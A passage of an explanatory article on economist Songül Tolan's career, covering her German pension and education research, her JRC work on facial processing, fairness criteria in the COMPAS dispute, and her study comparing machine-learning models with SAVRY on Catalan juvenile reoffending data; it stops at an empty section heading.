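# Songül Tolan: career and research on algorithmic fairness and AI's effect on occupations

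## From labour economics in Berlin to AI research at the Joint Research Centre

Songül Tolan is an economist who moved from studying pensions and education to studying artificial intelligence. After completing her doctorate in Berlin in 2017, she joined the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's in-house science service, in Seville. Her AI research there was mainly about fairness when algorithms are used to judge people, which she studied using records of young offenders in Catalonia, and about which occupations depend on the abilities that AI researchers are trying to reproduce in machines. She wrote most of this work with colleagues, many of them computer scientists.

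### Economics in Berlin

Her earliest paper listed in IDEAS/RePEc, a bibliography of economics research, is from 2012 (*Songuel Tolan*). *Children at Risk* (Michaelsen and Tolan, 2012) examines whether a failed harvest does lasting harm to children's health in rural Mexico. It uses the Mexican Family Life Survey for 2002 and 2005, which recorded children's heights and the economic shocks that families remembered since 1997. Two to three years after a crop loss, affected children were on average 0.4 standard deviations shorter for their age than other children. The probability of being stunted, meaning far below the normal height for their age, was 20 percentage points higher among affected boys and 27 points higher among affected children aged 25 to 60 months. Treating these gaps as effects of crop loss assumes that the losses are close to random, since a child has no influence on the harvest.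 That is plausible for bad weather, but a family on poor land may lose crops more often and also have shorter children for other reasons.

By 2015 Tolan was writing for DIW Berlin, the German Institute for Economic Research, beginning with a German-language overview of flexible retirement. She worked in its Public Economics department and wrote her thesis, "Partial Retirement, Financial Student Aid, and Labor Market Outcomes", at the Freie Universität Berlin. Her supervisors were Peter Haan, of DIW Berlin and the Freie Universität, and Arthur van Soest, of Tilburg University. DIW Berlin published a staff notice, *Songül Tolan has successfully defended her dissertation*, on 14 November 2017, but the date of the defence is not public.

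Partial retirement, the first subject in the thesis title, means cutting one's hours in the last job before retiring. Governments hope that this option will keep people in work longer. Tolan (2017), in *The Effect of Partial Retirement on Labor Supply*, pointed out that it can increase labour supply by keeping on people who would otherwise have left for early retirement or unemployment, but can also reduce it when people who would otherwise have continued full time switch to half-time work. She studied the German scheme, Altersteilzeit, under which employees could halve their hours from age 55 while employers or the Federal Employment Agency topped up their wages and pension entitlements.

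Her method was a structural model, which means that she wrote down how a person decides and then used data to estimate the quantities in that description. The person in the model is a West German man with a job at 54. Each year from 55 he either keeps working full time or leaves by one of three routes: regular retirement, a spell of unemployment that bridges the gap to retirement, or one to six years of partial retirement. He may also lose his job, and his employer may not offer partial retirement at all. In any year his well-being is

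U = γ · (C^(1−ρ) − 1) / (1 − ρ) + Γ + ε

where C is his income (the model has him spend all of it), γ is the weight he gives to consumption, ρ is his aversion to risk, Γ is the value he puts on free time in his current status, and ε is a random shock. Γ is zero in full-time work. He picks the route with the highest expected total over the rest of his life, counting later years for less and allowing for the chance that he dies first. Tolan estimated the unknown quantities from German social insurance records, which link men's employment histories to their pension entitlements. She could then change the pension rules inside the model and compute what the same men would do. Economists call this a counterfactual simulation.

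In these simulations, opening partial retirement to everyone lengthened working lives by about a year but reduced the total volume of work, by 7.35% on average with a normal retirement age of 65 and by 4.48% with one of 67. For example, a man who works half time from 60 to 64 instead of full time from 60 to 63 stops a year later, but does the equivalent of two years of full-time work instead of three.

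Subsidies for partial retirement hardly changed people's behaviour, but they did affect public finances. In the draft of June 2017, Tolan found that partial retirement worsened public balances in almost every simulation, except when the state paid no subsidy and the normal retirement age was 67. In the abstract of the version that DIW Berlin issued, Tolan was more pessimistic and called the fiscal consequences negative, though much less so without compensation for lost wages and pensions. In both versions, Tolan found that the scheme narrows inequality in pension income.

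A better design could reverse this result. In *Labor Supply and Fiscal Effects of Partial Retirement*, Haan and Tolan (2019) varied when people could enter partial retirement and when they could draw a pension. The volume of employment rose by up to 3.4% when partial retirement was available only from the early retirement age, probably because many people that age would otherwise stop working altogether, so half-time work displaces less full-time work. When people could also combine part-time earnings with part of their pension, both they and the institutions gained financially.

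The second strand of her Berlin research concerned education. Economists usually assume exponential discounting, in which each further year of delay reduces the value of a benefit by the same proportion. A benefit t years away then has the weight δ^t, with δ a little below 1. Someone with hyperbolic preferences gives the present extra weight. In the simplest version, the weight of every future year is also multiplied by a factor β, again below 1, so the weights are 1, βδ, βδ² and so on. Such a person may sincerely plan to start a course next year, then drop the plan when the time comes, because the cost is now immediate while the reward is still in the future.

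Kemptner and Tolan (2018), in *The role of time preferences in educational decision making*, found quantitative evidence of this inconsistency in the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running household survey. Such preferences are hard to separate from other reasons for leaving education early. In the 2016 version of the paper, Kemptner and Tolan used reforms that had changed the average number of years a degree took to identify how people discount the future. They then simulated an increase in state student aid, once as a gift and once as a loan repaid after graduation. The predicted outcomes differed substantially from those of a model with exponential discounting, which suggests that this standard assumption can mislead governments about student aid.

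### The JRC and HUMAINT

Tolan was still at DIW Berlin in November 2017, and her first working papers in a Joint Research Centre (JRC) series came out in 2018, so she moved sometime between the two. The JRC is the European Commission's science and knowledge service and supplies research to EU policymakers. In late 2017 it was starting the project HUMAINT, short for human behaviour and machine intelligence. Universitat Pompeu Fabra's *Emilia Gómez will lead the JRC project HUMAINT* announced a three-year project in Seville and an open call for postdoctoral researchers. HUMAINT was part of the JRC's Centre for Advanced Studies, which dates from 2016 and brings in outside scientists for projects of up to three years.

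HUMAINT aimed to advance the scientific understanding of human and machine intelligence, study how algorithms affect human behaviour, and inform policy makers about both, according to the Joint Research Centre's brochure *Centre for Advanced Studies*. The team combined machine learning, economics and cognitive science, and focused on criminal justice, work, child development (through experiments with social robots) and music, four settings where AI might matter a good deal to people.

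Tolan studied the first two, criminal justice and work. In criminal justice, the team used criminological assessments of defendants in Catalonia to compare human decisions with those of algorithms. The algorithms were machine-learning classifiers, programs that learn from past cases with known outcomes to sort new cases into classes, such as likely and unlikely to reoffend. For work, the team studied AI benchmarks to find out which human abilities AI research was concentrating on. A benchmark is a standard task with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare their systems, such as naming the objects in a fixed set of photographs.

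HUMAINT's kick-off workshop took place on 5 and 6 March 2018 at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona. Its aims included drawing up a research roadmap on human and machine intelligence and building a community of outside researchers to work with the project (Universitat Pompeu Fabra, *HUMAINT, project led by Emilia Gómez at the JRC*). The resulting report, *Assessing the impact of machine intelligence on human behaviour* (Gómez, Castillo and colleagues, 2018), has 26 authors, including Tolan. The following year she sat on the local committee of the project's first winter school (AI Watch, *HUMAINT Winter School*). The school offered an introduction to AI for policy makers, managers and journalists, and team projects for doctoral students and postdocs.

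Emilia Gómez, who led HUMAINT, also held a post at Universitat Pompeu Fabra and had a background in music computing. In *Assesing the impact of AI in human behaviour*, her lecture slides for the second winter school, Gómez (2022) raises familiar economic questions about any new technology: who benefits and who bears the cost, how much money and how many jobs are at stake, and how the short term differs from the long.

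Tolan worked most closely on fairness with Gómez, Carlos Castillo and Marius Miron, a machine-learning researcher who sat with her on the winter school committee. Castillo leads a research group on web science and social computing at Universitat Pompeu Fabra and coordinates a European project on non-discrimination in algorithmic hiring, according to *Carlos Castillo Ocaranza*, his profile at ICREA, the Catalan institution that funds senior research posts.

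The occupations research needed other skills. José Hernández-Orallo and Fernando Martínez-Plumed, computer scientists from the Universitat Politècnica de València, brought experience in measuring what AI systems can do. Annarosa Pesole and Enrique Fernández-Macías, who studied labour markets at the JRC, contributed knowledge of what people do at work.

Tolan's first AI papers were surveys of existing research. In 2018 she and the JRC economist Bertin Martens reviewed the literature on AI's effect on employment, incomes and growth. She was also the sole author of a review of algorithmic fairness that year.

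Tolan brought several habits of empirical economics with her to Seville. The clearest example is a study of online labour markets she wrote with Néstor Duch-Brown, Estrella Gomez-Herrera and Frank Mueller-Langer. It relates the responsiveness of labour supply and demand to "an exogenous change in platform policy", according to *Songül Tolan*, her profile page at the Brussels think tank Bruegel. "Exogenous" means that the change came from outside the behaviour under study. Like the crop failures in Mexico and the education reforms in Germany, such a change gives the researcher a reason to treat a difference in outcomes as an effect.

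In the Catalan research, the HUMAINT team also had a causal aim, which was to establish empirically where discrimination by algorithms comes from. Tolan again used public bodies' administrative records, as she had in her work on German pensions. The occupations research started from the task-based approach in labour economics, which describes a job as a bundle of tasks. According to the Joint Research Centre, the team extended this approach by adding the cognitive abilities that each task requires. The resulting method maps jobs but does not estimate any causal effect of AI on employment.

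### Diversity in AI research, and the uses of facial processing

Some of Tolan's JRC papers are about the people who build AI rather than its effects. *Songül Tolan*, an online bibliography of her computer science papers, includes a 2022 paper on DivinAI, a project that monitors diversity at AI conferences. Two more concern affective computing, the branch of AI that deals with human emotion. The first, from 2021, examined gender, geographic and "business" diversity at the field's main conference, where "business" means the mix of universities and companies. The second, from 2024, is about how to measure and foster diversity in the field.

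In *The landscape of facial processing applications*, published in *Scientific Reports*, Hupont, Tolan and colleagues (2022) surveyed systems that use images of faces to identify people, read their expressions or estimate traits such as age, as well as systems that alter the images. Isabelle Hupont was the first author, and the other co-authors were Hatice Gunes, of the University of Cambridge, and Gómez. Facial processing was then a focus of European lawmaking, and the four researchers wanted to know how the AI Act, still a Commission proposal, would treat it. The duties in the proposal depended mainly on a system's intended use rather than its technique, so they first had to find out what people used facial processing for.

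The team's keyword search for 2012 to 2021 found 37,194 scientific papers, but only 211 named a final application and reported concrete experiments or deployments. The team also checked the websites of 183 companies, and kept every use supported by at least three scientific papers or one company with a product. This left 60 applications: 20 that identify people, 7 that sort them into categories, 18 that recognise emotions and 15 others. Entertainment was the most common area, with 29 applications, and law enforcement had 24 (one application could count towards several areas).

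The authors then assigned each application to one of the proposal's four levels of risk, from prohibited uses down to minimal risk. The same technique could fall under different levels depending on how it was used. Emotion recognition was high-risk when police or border officers used it as a lie detector, but in many other settings the proposal required only that people be told they were exposed to it. The proposal prohibited identifying people in public spaces in real time for law enforcement, with exceptions such as the search for a missing child. The authors based these classifications on their own reading of the draft as it stood in June 2022 and warned that the law might still change.

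HUMAINT continued beyond its original three years. Knowledge4Policy's *Human behaviour and machine intelligence (HUMAINT)*, a Commission page last updated in March 2026, describes an established JRC team that develops methods for trustworthy AI and contributes to EU policy. It is less clear whether Tolan is still on the team. The facial-processing paper places her at the JRC in June 2022, and the undated entries at Bruegel and in EconBiz's *Songül Tolan*, a library record, give the same employer. Her publications continue until June 2025, when a study of how people predict reoffending with an algorithm's help appeared in *Artificial Intelligence and Law*, but the publication date does not show where she worked then.

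## What fairness means when an algorithm judges people

*Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (Tolan, 2018) is the clearest statement of Tolan's own views on AI, because she wrote it alone. The review came out in December 2018 as a JRC working paper within HUMAINT and covers algorithms that inform decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job or bail. These decisions depend on predictions. A school hiring teachers, for instance, has to predict from the applications how well each applicant's pupils will do. A machine-learning classifier makes that prediction from records of past cases.

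Tolan uses "bias" as a technical term for a systematic deviation from a true state. She treats fairness as a normative concept and bases her definition mainly on law. Under this definition, a decision is fair if it does not discriminate against people for belonging to a protected group, such as one defined by sex or race. Uncontrolled bias can make an algorithm unfair, but measuring the bias does not determine what fairness requires.

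EU law prohibits both direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating a person differently because they belong to a protected group. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule has different results for different groups, such as a minimum height for a job, which affects women and men differently. The law allows exceptions to either prohibition only rarely and case by case. The two prohibitions can conflict for a designer of algorithms, because making results more equal may require treating the groups differently.

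### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a tool that the American company Northpointe built to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. It converts the answers to a questionnaire, which does not ask about race, into a score from 1 to 10. Courts in many parts of the United States have used the score in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole.

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Its reporters had compared the scores of 7,214 people in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years, counting a new arrest as reoffending. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants had a medium or high score (Tolan's review gives 42% and 22%). Among those who did reoffend, 28% of black defendants and 48% of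 white defendants had a low score. Northpointe rejected the charge and, according to Tolan, argued that black and white defendants with equal scores were almost equally likely to reoffend.

In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) found that a data processing error had inflated the share of defendants who reoffended from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error hardly affected the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. But it did affect the figures for how often defendants with high scores reoffended, which matter more to Northpointe's defence.

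### Four definitions of fairness

ProPublica and Northpointe were measuring different things. In the formulas below, Y = 1 means that a person reoffends, and Ŷ = 1 means that the algorithm flags them as high risk. R is the risk score, and G is the protected group, a or b. P(x | y) is the share of people with y who also have x.

Demographic parity requires the algorithm to flag the same share of each group:

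P(Ŷ = 1 | G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = b)

Tolan objects that this formula ignores actual behaviour. A court could satisfy it by releasing carefully chosen low-risk people from one group and a random selection from the other. The people released at random would reoffend more often and give their group a bad record, which would then seem to justify harsher treatment. This can happen without ill will if the algorithm predicts more accurately for one group. The criterion also assumes that the groups pose equal risk, although their histories may have been very different.

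Error rate balance was ProPublica's criterion. It requires equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = b)

P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, G = a) = P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, G = b)

One idea of fairness is that an algorithm should make mistakes equally often for every group. Tolan objects that the authorities can improve these error rates without treating anyone better. If the police arrest more innocent people and the algorithm rates them as low risk, the false positive rate falls because the number of people who do not reoffend has grown.

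Calibration, the criterion in Northpointe's defence, concerns the scores instead of the flags:

P(Y = 1 | R = r, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, G = b) for every score r

According to Tolan, calibration often holds by default when the data contain enough features that reveal a person's group, so requiring it may change little. It can also be manipulated. Suppose half of a favoured group has a 20% risk of reoffending, the other half has a 60% risk, and a court detains anyone above 50%. Giving everyone in the group a score of 40% would be calibrated, but it would keep the riskier half out of detention, and nobody could detect this from the scores and outcomes alone.

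Individual fairness compares people instead of group averages and requires that similar people get similar predictions. The distance between two people's predictions should be no greater than the distance between their characteristics. This is difficult to apply because somebody must first decide which characteristics count and how to measure the distance, and the researchers who proposed the criterion left that open.

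### Why the criteria conflict

The following example is invented. A tool judges two groups of 100 people that differ in their base rates, the shares who reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 50 | 30 |
| Flagged as high risk | 50 | 30 |
| Flagged correctly | 30 | 18 |
| Share of flags that are right | 60% | 60% |
| False negative rate | 20 of 50 = 40% | 12 of 30 = 40% |
| False positive rate | 20 of 50 = 40% | 12 of 70 = 17% |

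The tool's flags are equally reliable in both groups, and it misses the same share of reoffenders in each. Yet people in group A who will not reoffend are more than twice as likely as those in group B to be wrongly flagged. This is because group A has more wrong flags and fewer people who do not reoffend.

No better choice of cut-off would remove the problem. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived it from an equation that holds for any tool of this kind:

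FPR = p / (1 − p) · (1 − PPV) / PPV · (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flags that are correct. If two groups have equal PPVs but different base rates, they cannot have both equal FPRs and equal FNRs. In the example, the tool could lower group A's FPR to 17% and keep its PPV at 60% only by flagging about 21 people instead of 50. It would then miss 74% of the group's reoffenders. In the COMPAS data, Chouldechova found base rates of 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With equal PPVs and equal FNRs, that gap alone would make the FPR 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants.

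Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar theorem for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). It concerns three conditions: calibration in each group, the same average score for reoffenders in both groups, and the same average score for non-reoffenders in both groups. All three can hold together only if both groups reoffend at the same rate or the predictions are perfect. Human judges face the same constraint, since the proof does not depend on how anyone arrives at the scores.

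Tolan treats calibration as another name for predictive parity, the requirement that PPV be equal across groups, but Chouldechova distinguishes them. Calibration compares people with the same score, while predictive parity compares everybody above the cut-off. Suppose a tool flags everyone who scores 60% or more, and the flagged people mostly score 60% in one group and 90% in another. Even if each score means the same in both groups, the flags will be right more often in the second. Both criteria were used in the COMPAS dispute. According to Chouldechova, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp argued from calibration in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, and Northpointe argued from predictive parity.

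Tolan concludes from these theorems that nobody can claim to be objective when adjusting an algorithm for fairness, because choosing a fairness criterion is a moral decision when base rates differ.

### How severe the conflict is

One reply is that most of the conflicting criteria are not requirements of fairness. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, imagines people who each receive a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads and are then randomly assigned to one of two rooms. An algorithm gives the number on the label as the score and predicts heads if it is above one half. This algorithm is perfectly fair, and no other method would predict better. Suppose room A has 12 coins with a 75% chance of heads and 8 with 12.5%, while room B has 10 coins with 60% and 10 with 40%. The expected number of heads is 10 out of 20 in each room, but the expected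 false positive rate is 30% in room A and 40% in room B, and the expected false negative rates are 10% and 40%. Of the eleven criteria that Hedden considers, only calibration always holds in such a case.

If Hedden is right, a regulator need not weigh calibration against equal error rates as competing requirements of fairness, and Tolan gives error rate balance too much importance. Hedden's example refutes the claim that unequal error rates are unfair in themselves, but it does not show that COMPAS is fair. As Hedden acknowledges, rooms have no history of oppression and do not affect how coins land, whereas race can influence both people's circumstances and their behaviour. Critics press this point in *People Are Not Coins*, and argue in a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute that Hedden's reasoning does not cover most automated decision systems now in use. Hedden also accepts that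 unequal error rates may be evidence of unfairness, and that a fair prediction can contribute to an unfair decision.

Another reply is to keep the criteria but require less than perfect equality. Bell, Bynum, Drushchak and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, showed that many models can satisfy seemingly incompatible criteria if small differences are allowed. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites their tests on 18 real datasets as evidence that the practical trade-offs are often smaller than the theorems imply. But Kleinberg and colleagues had already proved that the three conditions can hold approximately only if base rates are nearly equal or predictions nearly perfect. A tolerance of a few percentage points may be enough for some datasets, but it would not have covered the 22-point gap that ProPublica found.

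Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, calculated how much unfairness there must be. They assume scores that are accurate on average for the population as a whole, though not necessarily for each group. For a yes-or-no outcome, a weighted sum of the differences in calibration and in average scores between groups A and B then equals

mean squared error × (A's share of reoffenders − A's share of non-reoffenders)

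The mean squared error is the average squared gap between the predicted probability of reoffending and the outcome, which is 1 if the person reoffends and 0 if not. In the invented example, a flag counts as a score of 60% and no flag as a score of 27%, because those are the shares of flagged and unflagged people who reoffend. The mean squared error is 0.213. Group A makes up 62.5% of the people who reoffend and 41.7% of those who don't, a difference of 0.208. Multiplying the two figures gives a total of 0.044. Only a quarter of that total comes from the unequal false positive rates, and the rest comes from the people without a flag, of whom 40% reoffend in group A and 17% in group B.

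A fairness adjustment that leaves accuracy unchanged can therefore only replace one kind of unfairness with another, while better predictions reduce the total. When Elzayn and Goldin trained models on the COMPAS data, the total fell as the models became more accurate. Standard fairness methods that reduced one disparity tended to increase another, and the total rose too. The total is an imperfect measure, because disparities in opposite directions cancel out and wrongly recorded outcomes count as true. Accurate predictions are also hard to make in criminal justice. For pairs in which one defendant reoffended and the other did not, COMPAS ranked the two correctly only about 64% of the time in ProPublica's analysis.

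Theoretical work from 2026 both weakens and extends the case that fairness criteria conflict. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* drops the assumption that people behave the same whatever the algorithm does. If they respond to it, and the designer can also set the stakes, error rate balance and predictive parity can hold together even between quite different groups. This proves that such a system is possible in a model, but a court cannot freely adjust penalties to satisfy both criteria. *The Pokémon Theorem* extends the analysis from particular combinations of criteria to every finite checklist, and finds that the gap in base rates determines the rate at which fairness trades off against predictive information.

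### Where unfairness comes from

Satisfying a fairness criterion achieves little if the data are wrong, and Tolan devotes much of her review to how data go wrong. Court records, for example, show whether released defendants reoffended but not what jailed defendants would have done, a problem researchers call selective labels. If judges jailed people for reasons missing from the data, a model's predictions about those people will be wrong when it is trained only on released defendants. Where courts assign cases to judges at random, researchers can partly correct for this with econometric methods that compare strict and lenient judges who saw similar defendants.

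Samples can also leave people out. Tolan gives the example of Street Bump, a smartphone app that detected potholes as people drove over them. A city that sent repair crews where the app reported damage would neglect neighbourhoods where fewer people could afford a smartphone.

Rearrest is a poor proxy for crime if the police watch one group more closely than another. Much of group A's higher base rate in the invented example could then come from policing, and a score calibrated to arrests would reproduce it. All the criteria that use Y have this weakness. Some researchers count only violent offences, for which arrests seem to track crime better, but the only general solution Tolan found in the literature was better measurement.

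Developers add assumptions when they choose the data, the outcome to predict and the fairness criterion. COMPAS predicts reoffending, while a judge may also want to deter others, rehabilitate the offender or impose a fitting punishment. A court that relies on the score may narrow its aims without anyone deciding that it should. Decisions also feed back into later data. Someone who never gets a business loan has less chance to improve their finances, so they look like a bad risk the next time they apply.

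Tolan thinks hiding sex or race from a model does not prevent discrimination on those grounds, because other features in large datasets almost always carry the same information. Using the protected characteristic in training but not in prediction fails for the same reason. Hiding it can even make the results worse. According to ProPublica, women in Broward County with a high COMPAS score reoffended at a rate of 47.5%, against 61.2% for men, so a score that ignores sex overstates women's risk of reoffending. Pessach and Shmueli (2020), in a survey of the field, give an example from hiring. If disadvantaged candidates who scored 1100 on a college admission test perform as well as privileged candidates who scored 1400, an employer who applies one cut-off to everyone will turn away able people.

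The statistical case against blindness to sensitive data is strong, but it leaves a legal problem. Equal error rates may require a different cut-off for each group, which comes close to direct discrimination. The EU's data protection regulation, which has applied since May 2018, also addresses profiling based on sensitive data. People also have good reason not to trust a lender with it. Tolan describes a proposed protocol that would let a regulator check a model while the sensitive data stay encrypted. She adds that somebody would still have to decide who performs the audits and who pays for them.

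### Choosing case by case

Tolan concludes that no definition of fairness suits every decision, so people must choose the criteria case by case. They should ask who the stakeholders are, what role each has, what each stands to lose from the decision now and in the long term, and whether legal or moral foundations already exist. Developers need domain experts to answer these questions. They also need to build systems that people can understand well enough to challenge, and to audit those systems repeatedly, because no algorithm stays fair without readjustment.

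A false positive does serious harm if a high score leads to jail, but it may do none if the same score leads to an offer of support (Deborah Hellman, *Algorithmic Fairness*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2025).

Tolan's questions are not enough for a regulator, because ProPublica and Northpointe could have answered all of them and still disagreed about which errors matter most. Her review gives no rule for settling such a disagreement and no limit on how large a disparity may be. It also leaves developers free to choose whichever criterion their product already meets, which by her own account will often be calibration. A regulator could require them to justify their choice before deployment and publish their results on the other criteria. Elzayn and Goldin's argument supports such reporting, since they hold that regulators should ask how much unfairness of each type an algorithm produces.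 *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, argues for common standards of fair decision making, which would leave less to each developer's judgement.

Even full reporting would cover only the algorithm. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that statistical properties have "at best a nebulous relationship with real-world outcomes for people", and that one has to examine a system within the organisation that uses it. A judge may follow a risk score for some defendants and override it for others, and testing the score alone would not reveal this. Tolan called in 2018 for research on how people use such advice, and later took part in some using data from Catalonia.

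## Testing risk prediction on juvenile justice data from Catalonia

*Why Machine Learning May Lead to Unfairness* (Tolan, Miron, Gómez and Castillo, 2019) used records of young offenders in Catalonia to compare machine-learning models with SAVRY, a checklist that helps professionals judge the risk of violence by young people. The models predicted reoffending slightly better, but more of their mistakes disadvantaged foreigners and men. The paper won the best paper award at the International Conference on AI and Law in Montreal.

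### How SAVRY works

SAVRY stands for Structured Assessment of Violence Risk in Youth. A professional rates a young person as low, moderate or high on 24 risk factors, which cover their history, social surroundings and individual traits. The manual gives benchmarks for the ratings. Past violence, for example, is rated low for no earlier violent acts, moderate for one or two, and high for three or more. The professional also records which of six protective factors are present, such as a strong interest in school or work. According to Crimipedia's *SAVRY* (2015), a professional can also mark a factor as critical in a particular case.

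Finally, the professional rates the overall risk of violent reoffending as low, moderate or high. This rating tends to rise with the sum of the 24 risk factors but, unlike a COMPAS score, does not come from a formula.

In a blog post about the study, *Machine Learning may lead to unfairness*, Miron and Tolan say SAVRY is expensive because experts need time to gather the information. A model that predicted as well from existing court records would save much of this work. They add that SAVRY was mainly for violent crimes and male offenders.

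### The data and the models

The records cover all 4,753 people who finished a sentence in the Catalan juvenile justice system in 2010. They committed their offences between 2002 and 2010, when they were aged 12 to 17. The study used their reoffending status at the end of 2015 and concentrated on the 855 who had a SAVRY assessment. Professionals made these assessments towards the end of the sentences, so the ratings did not affect the sentences. The outcome is therefore known for both high-risk and low-risk people, which avoids the selective labels problem that Tolan had described in her review.

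Of the 855, 321 reoffended. Base rates differed widely between groups (the numbers of people below follow from the percentages in the paper):

| Group | People | Reoffended | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 747 | 299 | 40% |
| Women | 108 | 22 | 20% |
| Spaniards | 524 | 168 | 32% |
| Foreigners | 331 | 153 | 46% |
| Latin Americans | 155 | 69 | 45% |
| Maghrebis (from north-west Africa) | 127 | 70 | 55% |

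The team trained models on three sets of information. The first contained demographics and criminal history, such as age, sex, nationality and earlier crimes. The second contained everything from the SAVRY assessment, including the expert's final rating, and the third combined the two. The team tried seven types of algorithm and examined two closely for fairness: logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability, and a small neural network.

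They had no separate group of people to test on, so they used cross-validation. They divided the records into ten parts and tested each model on each part in turn, after training it on the other nine. They repeated this 50 times with different random divisions. Each time they trained a model, they held back a tenth of the training set to tune it and choose the cut-off for high risk. They chose the cut-off with the best balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of reoffenders classed correctly and the share of non-reoffenders classed correctly.

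### More accurate, but less even

Tolan and colleagues measured accuracy with the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Sum of SAVRY's 24 risk factors | 0.64 |
| Expert's final rating | 0.66 |
| Best model using SAVRY information | 0.66 |
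| Best model using demographics and criminal history | 0.70 |
| Best model using both | 0.71 |

With only the SAVRY information, which included the expert's own rating, the best machine learning models matched that rating. Models improved on it when they used demographics and criminal history, and adding the costly SAVRY assessment to these data raised the AUC by just 0.01.

Those same features made the errors more uneven. The models wrongly classed foreigners who did not reoffend as high risk almost twice as often as Spaniards who did not reoffend. They were less likely to miss foreigners who did reoffend. Models using demographics and criminal history also wrongly flagged men more often than women, and were more likely to miss women who reoffended than men who did.

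For foreigners as a group, the SAVRY sum and the expert ratings came much closer to equal error rates than the models did. Tolan and colleagues treated a ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 as acceptable, a range that comes from US law and has no legal force in Catalonia. But the average for foreigners hid a disparity against Maghrebis, whom both the SAVRY sum and the experts wrongly flagged more often than Spaniards. The experts' disparity was larger. The experts also wrongly flagged women less often than men.

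The SAVRY sum came close to error rate balance because it hardly differed by nationality. Foreigners averaged 16.3 points and Spaniards 15.3, out of a possible 48. Foreigners scored higher on some factors, such as disrupted care in childhood, and Spaniards on others, such as attention problems. But foreigners reoffended far more often, so the same sum must on average have meant a higher risk for a foreigner than for a Spaniard. The impossibility theorems would lead one to expect this trade-off between error rate balance and calibration.

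The models' predictions, by contrast, reflected the difference in base rates. In the logistic regression with all the features, being Maghrebi raised the predicted probability of reoffending by about 15 percentage points, and being female lowered it by about 20, with other features held equal. The only SAVRY feature among the ten most important was the expert's final rating. Models that used only SAVRY information still showed a disparity against Maghrebis, so removing nationality would not have eliminated it.

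### How far the comparison holds

The experts' final SAVRY rating concerns violent reoffending, but the study's outcome was rearrest for any offence. If an expert correctly judged that a boy was unlikely to be violent and the police later arrested him for theft, the study counted the rating as a mistake. The models had learned to predict rearrest itself, so some of their lead of 0.05 over the experts may come from this mismatch. The four researchers also acknowledged that stricter policing may have inflated the rearrest rates of some minorities.

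Tolan and colleagues also had to choose a cut-off for the expert ratings. They counted only "high" as a prediction of reoffending and grouped "moderate" with "low", because this gave the best balanced accuracy. This choice makes the experts look lenient, and the disparities might be different if moderate ratings counted as high risk.

The sample was small and skewed toward young people with a higher risk of violence, because professionals tended to use SAVRY for them. The false negative rate for women is based on 22 reoffenders, and the false positive rate for Maghrebis on 57 people who did not reoffend. The study's confidence intervals show how much results varied over 50 repetitions with the same 855 people, so they understate the uncertainty about anyone else. The year of the main crime was among the strongest predictors. Everyone in the data finished a sentence in 2010, so the year partly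 reflects how long a case had lasted, and a model that relies on it might do worse on people released in another year.

These limits weaken the claim that machine learning beats professional judgement more than they weaken the warning about fairness. A developer who trained a model on these records would have got the same uneven errors, whatever caused them.

### Looking for the causes

Miron led a follow-up with the same co-authors, *Evaluating causes of algorithmic bias in juvenile criminal recidivism*, published online in June 2020 and in the 2021 volume of *Artificial Intelligence and Law*. The team altered the training data to see which disparities would disappear, but did not recommend the alterations as remedies.

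To test the role of base rates, they repeated some of a group's cases in the training data until its reoffending rate there matched the reference group's. This lowered AUC by about 0.01. To test the role of features that reveal sex or nationality, they used an existing method, "learning fair representations", which re-encodes each person's record to remove information about the group. This lowered AUC by about 0.06.

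Both alterations generally narrowed the gaps, which suggests that both causes matter, but neither guaranteed fairness. Logistic regression with demographics and criminal history had wrongly flagged men three or four times as often as women. In some tests after the alterations, the disparity reversed and women fared worse. Equalising base rates between foreigners and Spaniards left Maghrebis outside the accepted range, and the neural network began to favour Latin Americans. When the models used only SAVRY information, equalising base rates had less effect, so other properties of the data or the algorithms must have contributed.

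The gain in equality after the alterations came partly from wrongly flagging more Spaniards, the group that had been better off. In models that used all the features, removing group information increased false positives among Spaniards without reducing them among foreigners, which a regulator who looked only at the ratio between the two groups would record as an improvement.

The team also distinguished fixed features, such as nationality, age at the time of the crime and past offences, from those a young person can change, such as drug use and choice of friends. Practitioners use SAVRY partly to choose treatment that will change the latter. If a sentence depended on a score made up only of fixed features, nothing a young person did could improve that score, which would conflict with the aim of returning offenders to society.

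In the unaltered models, the ten most important features were all fixed or part of the person's history. Equalising base rates hardly changed this, and sex or nationality even became the most important feature. Removing group information made the models rely more on changeable SAVRY features, but it also reduced accuracy more than any other alteration.

### Whether a few measures are enough

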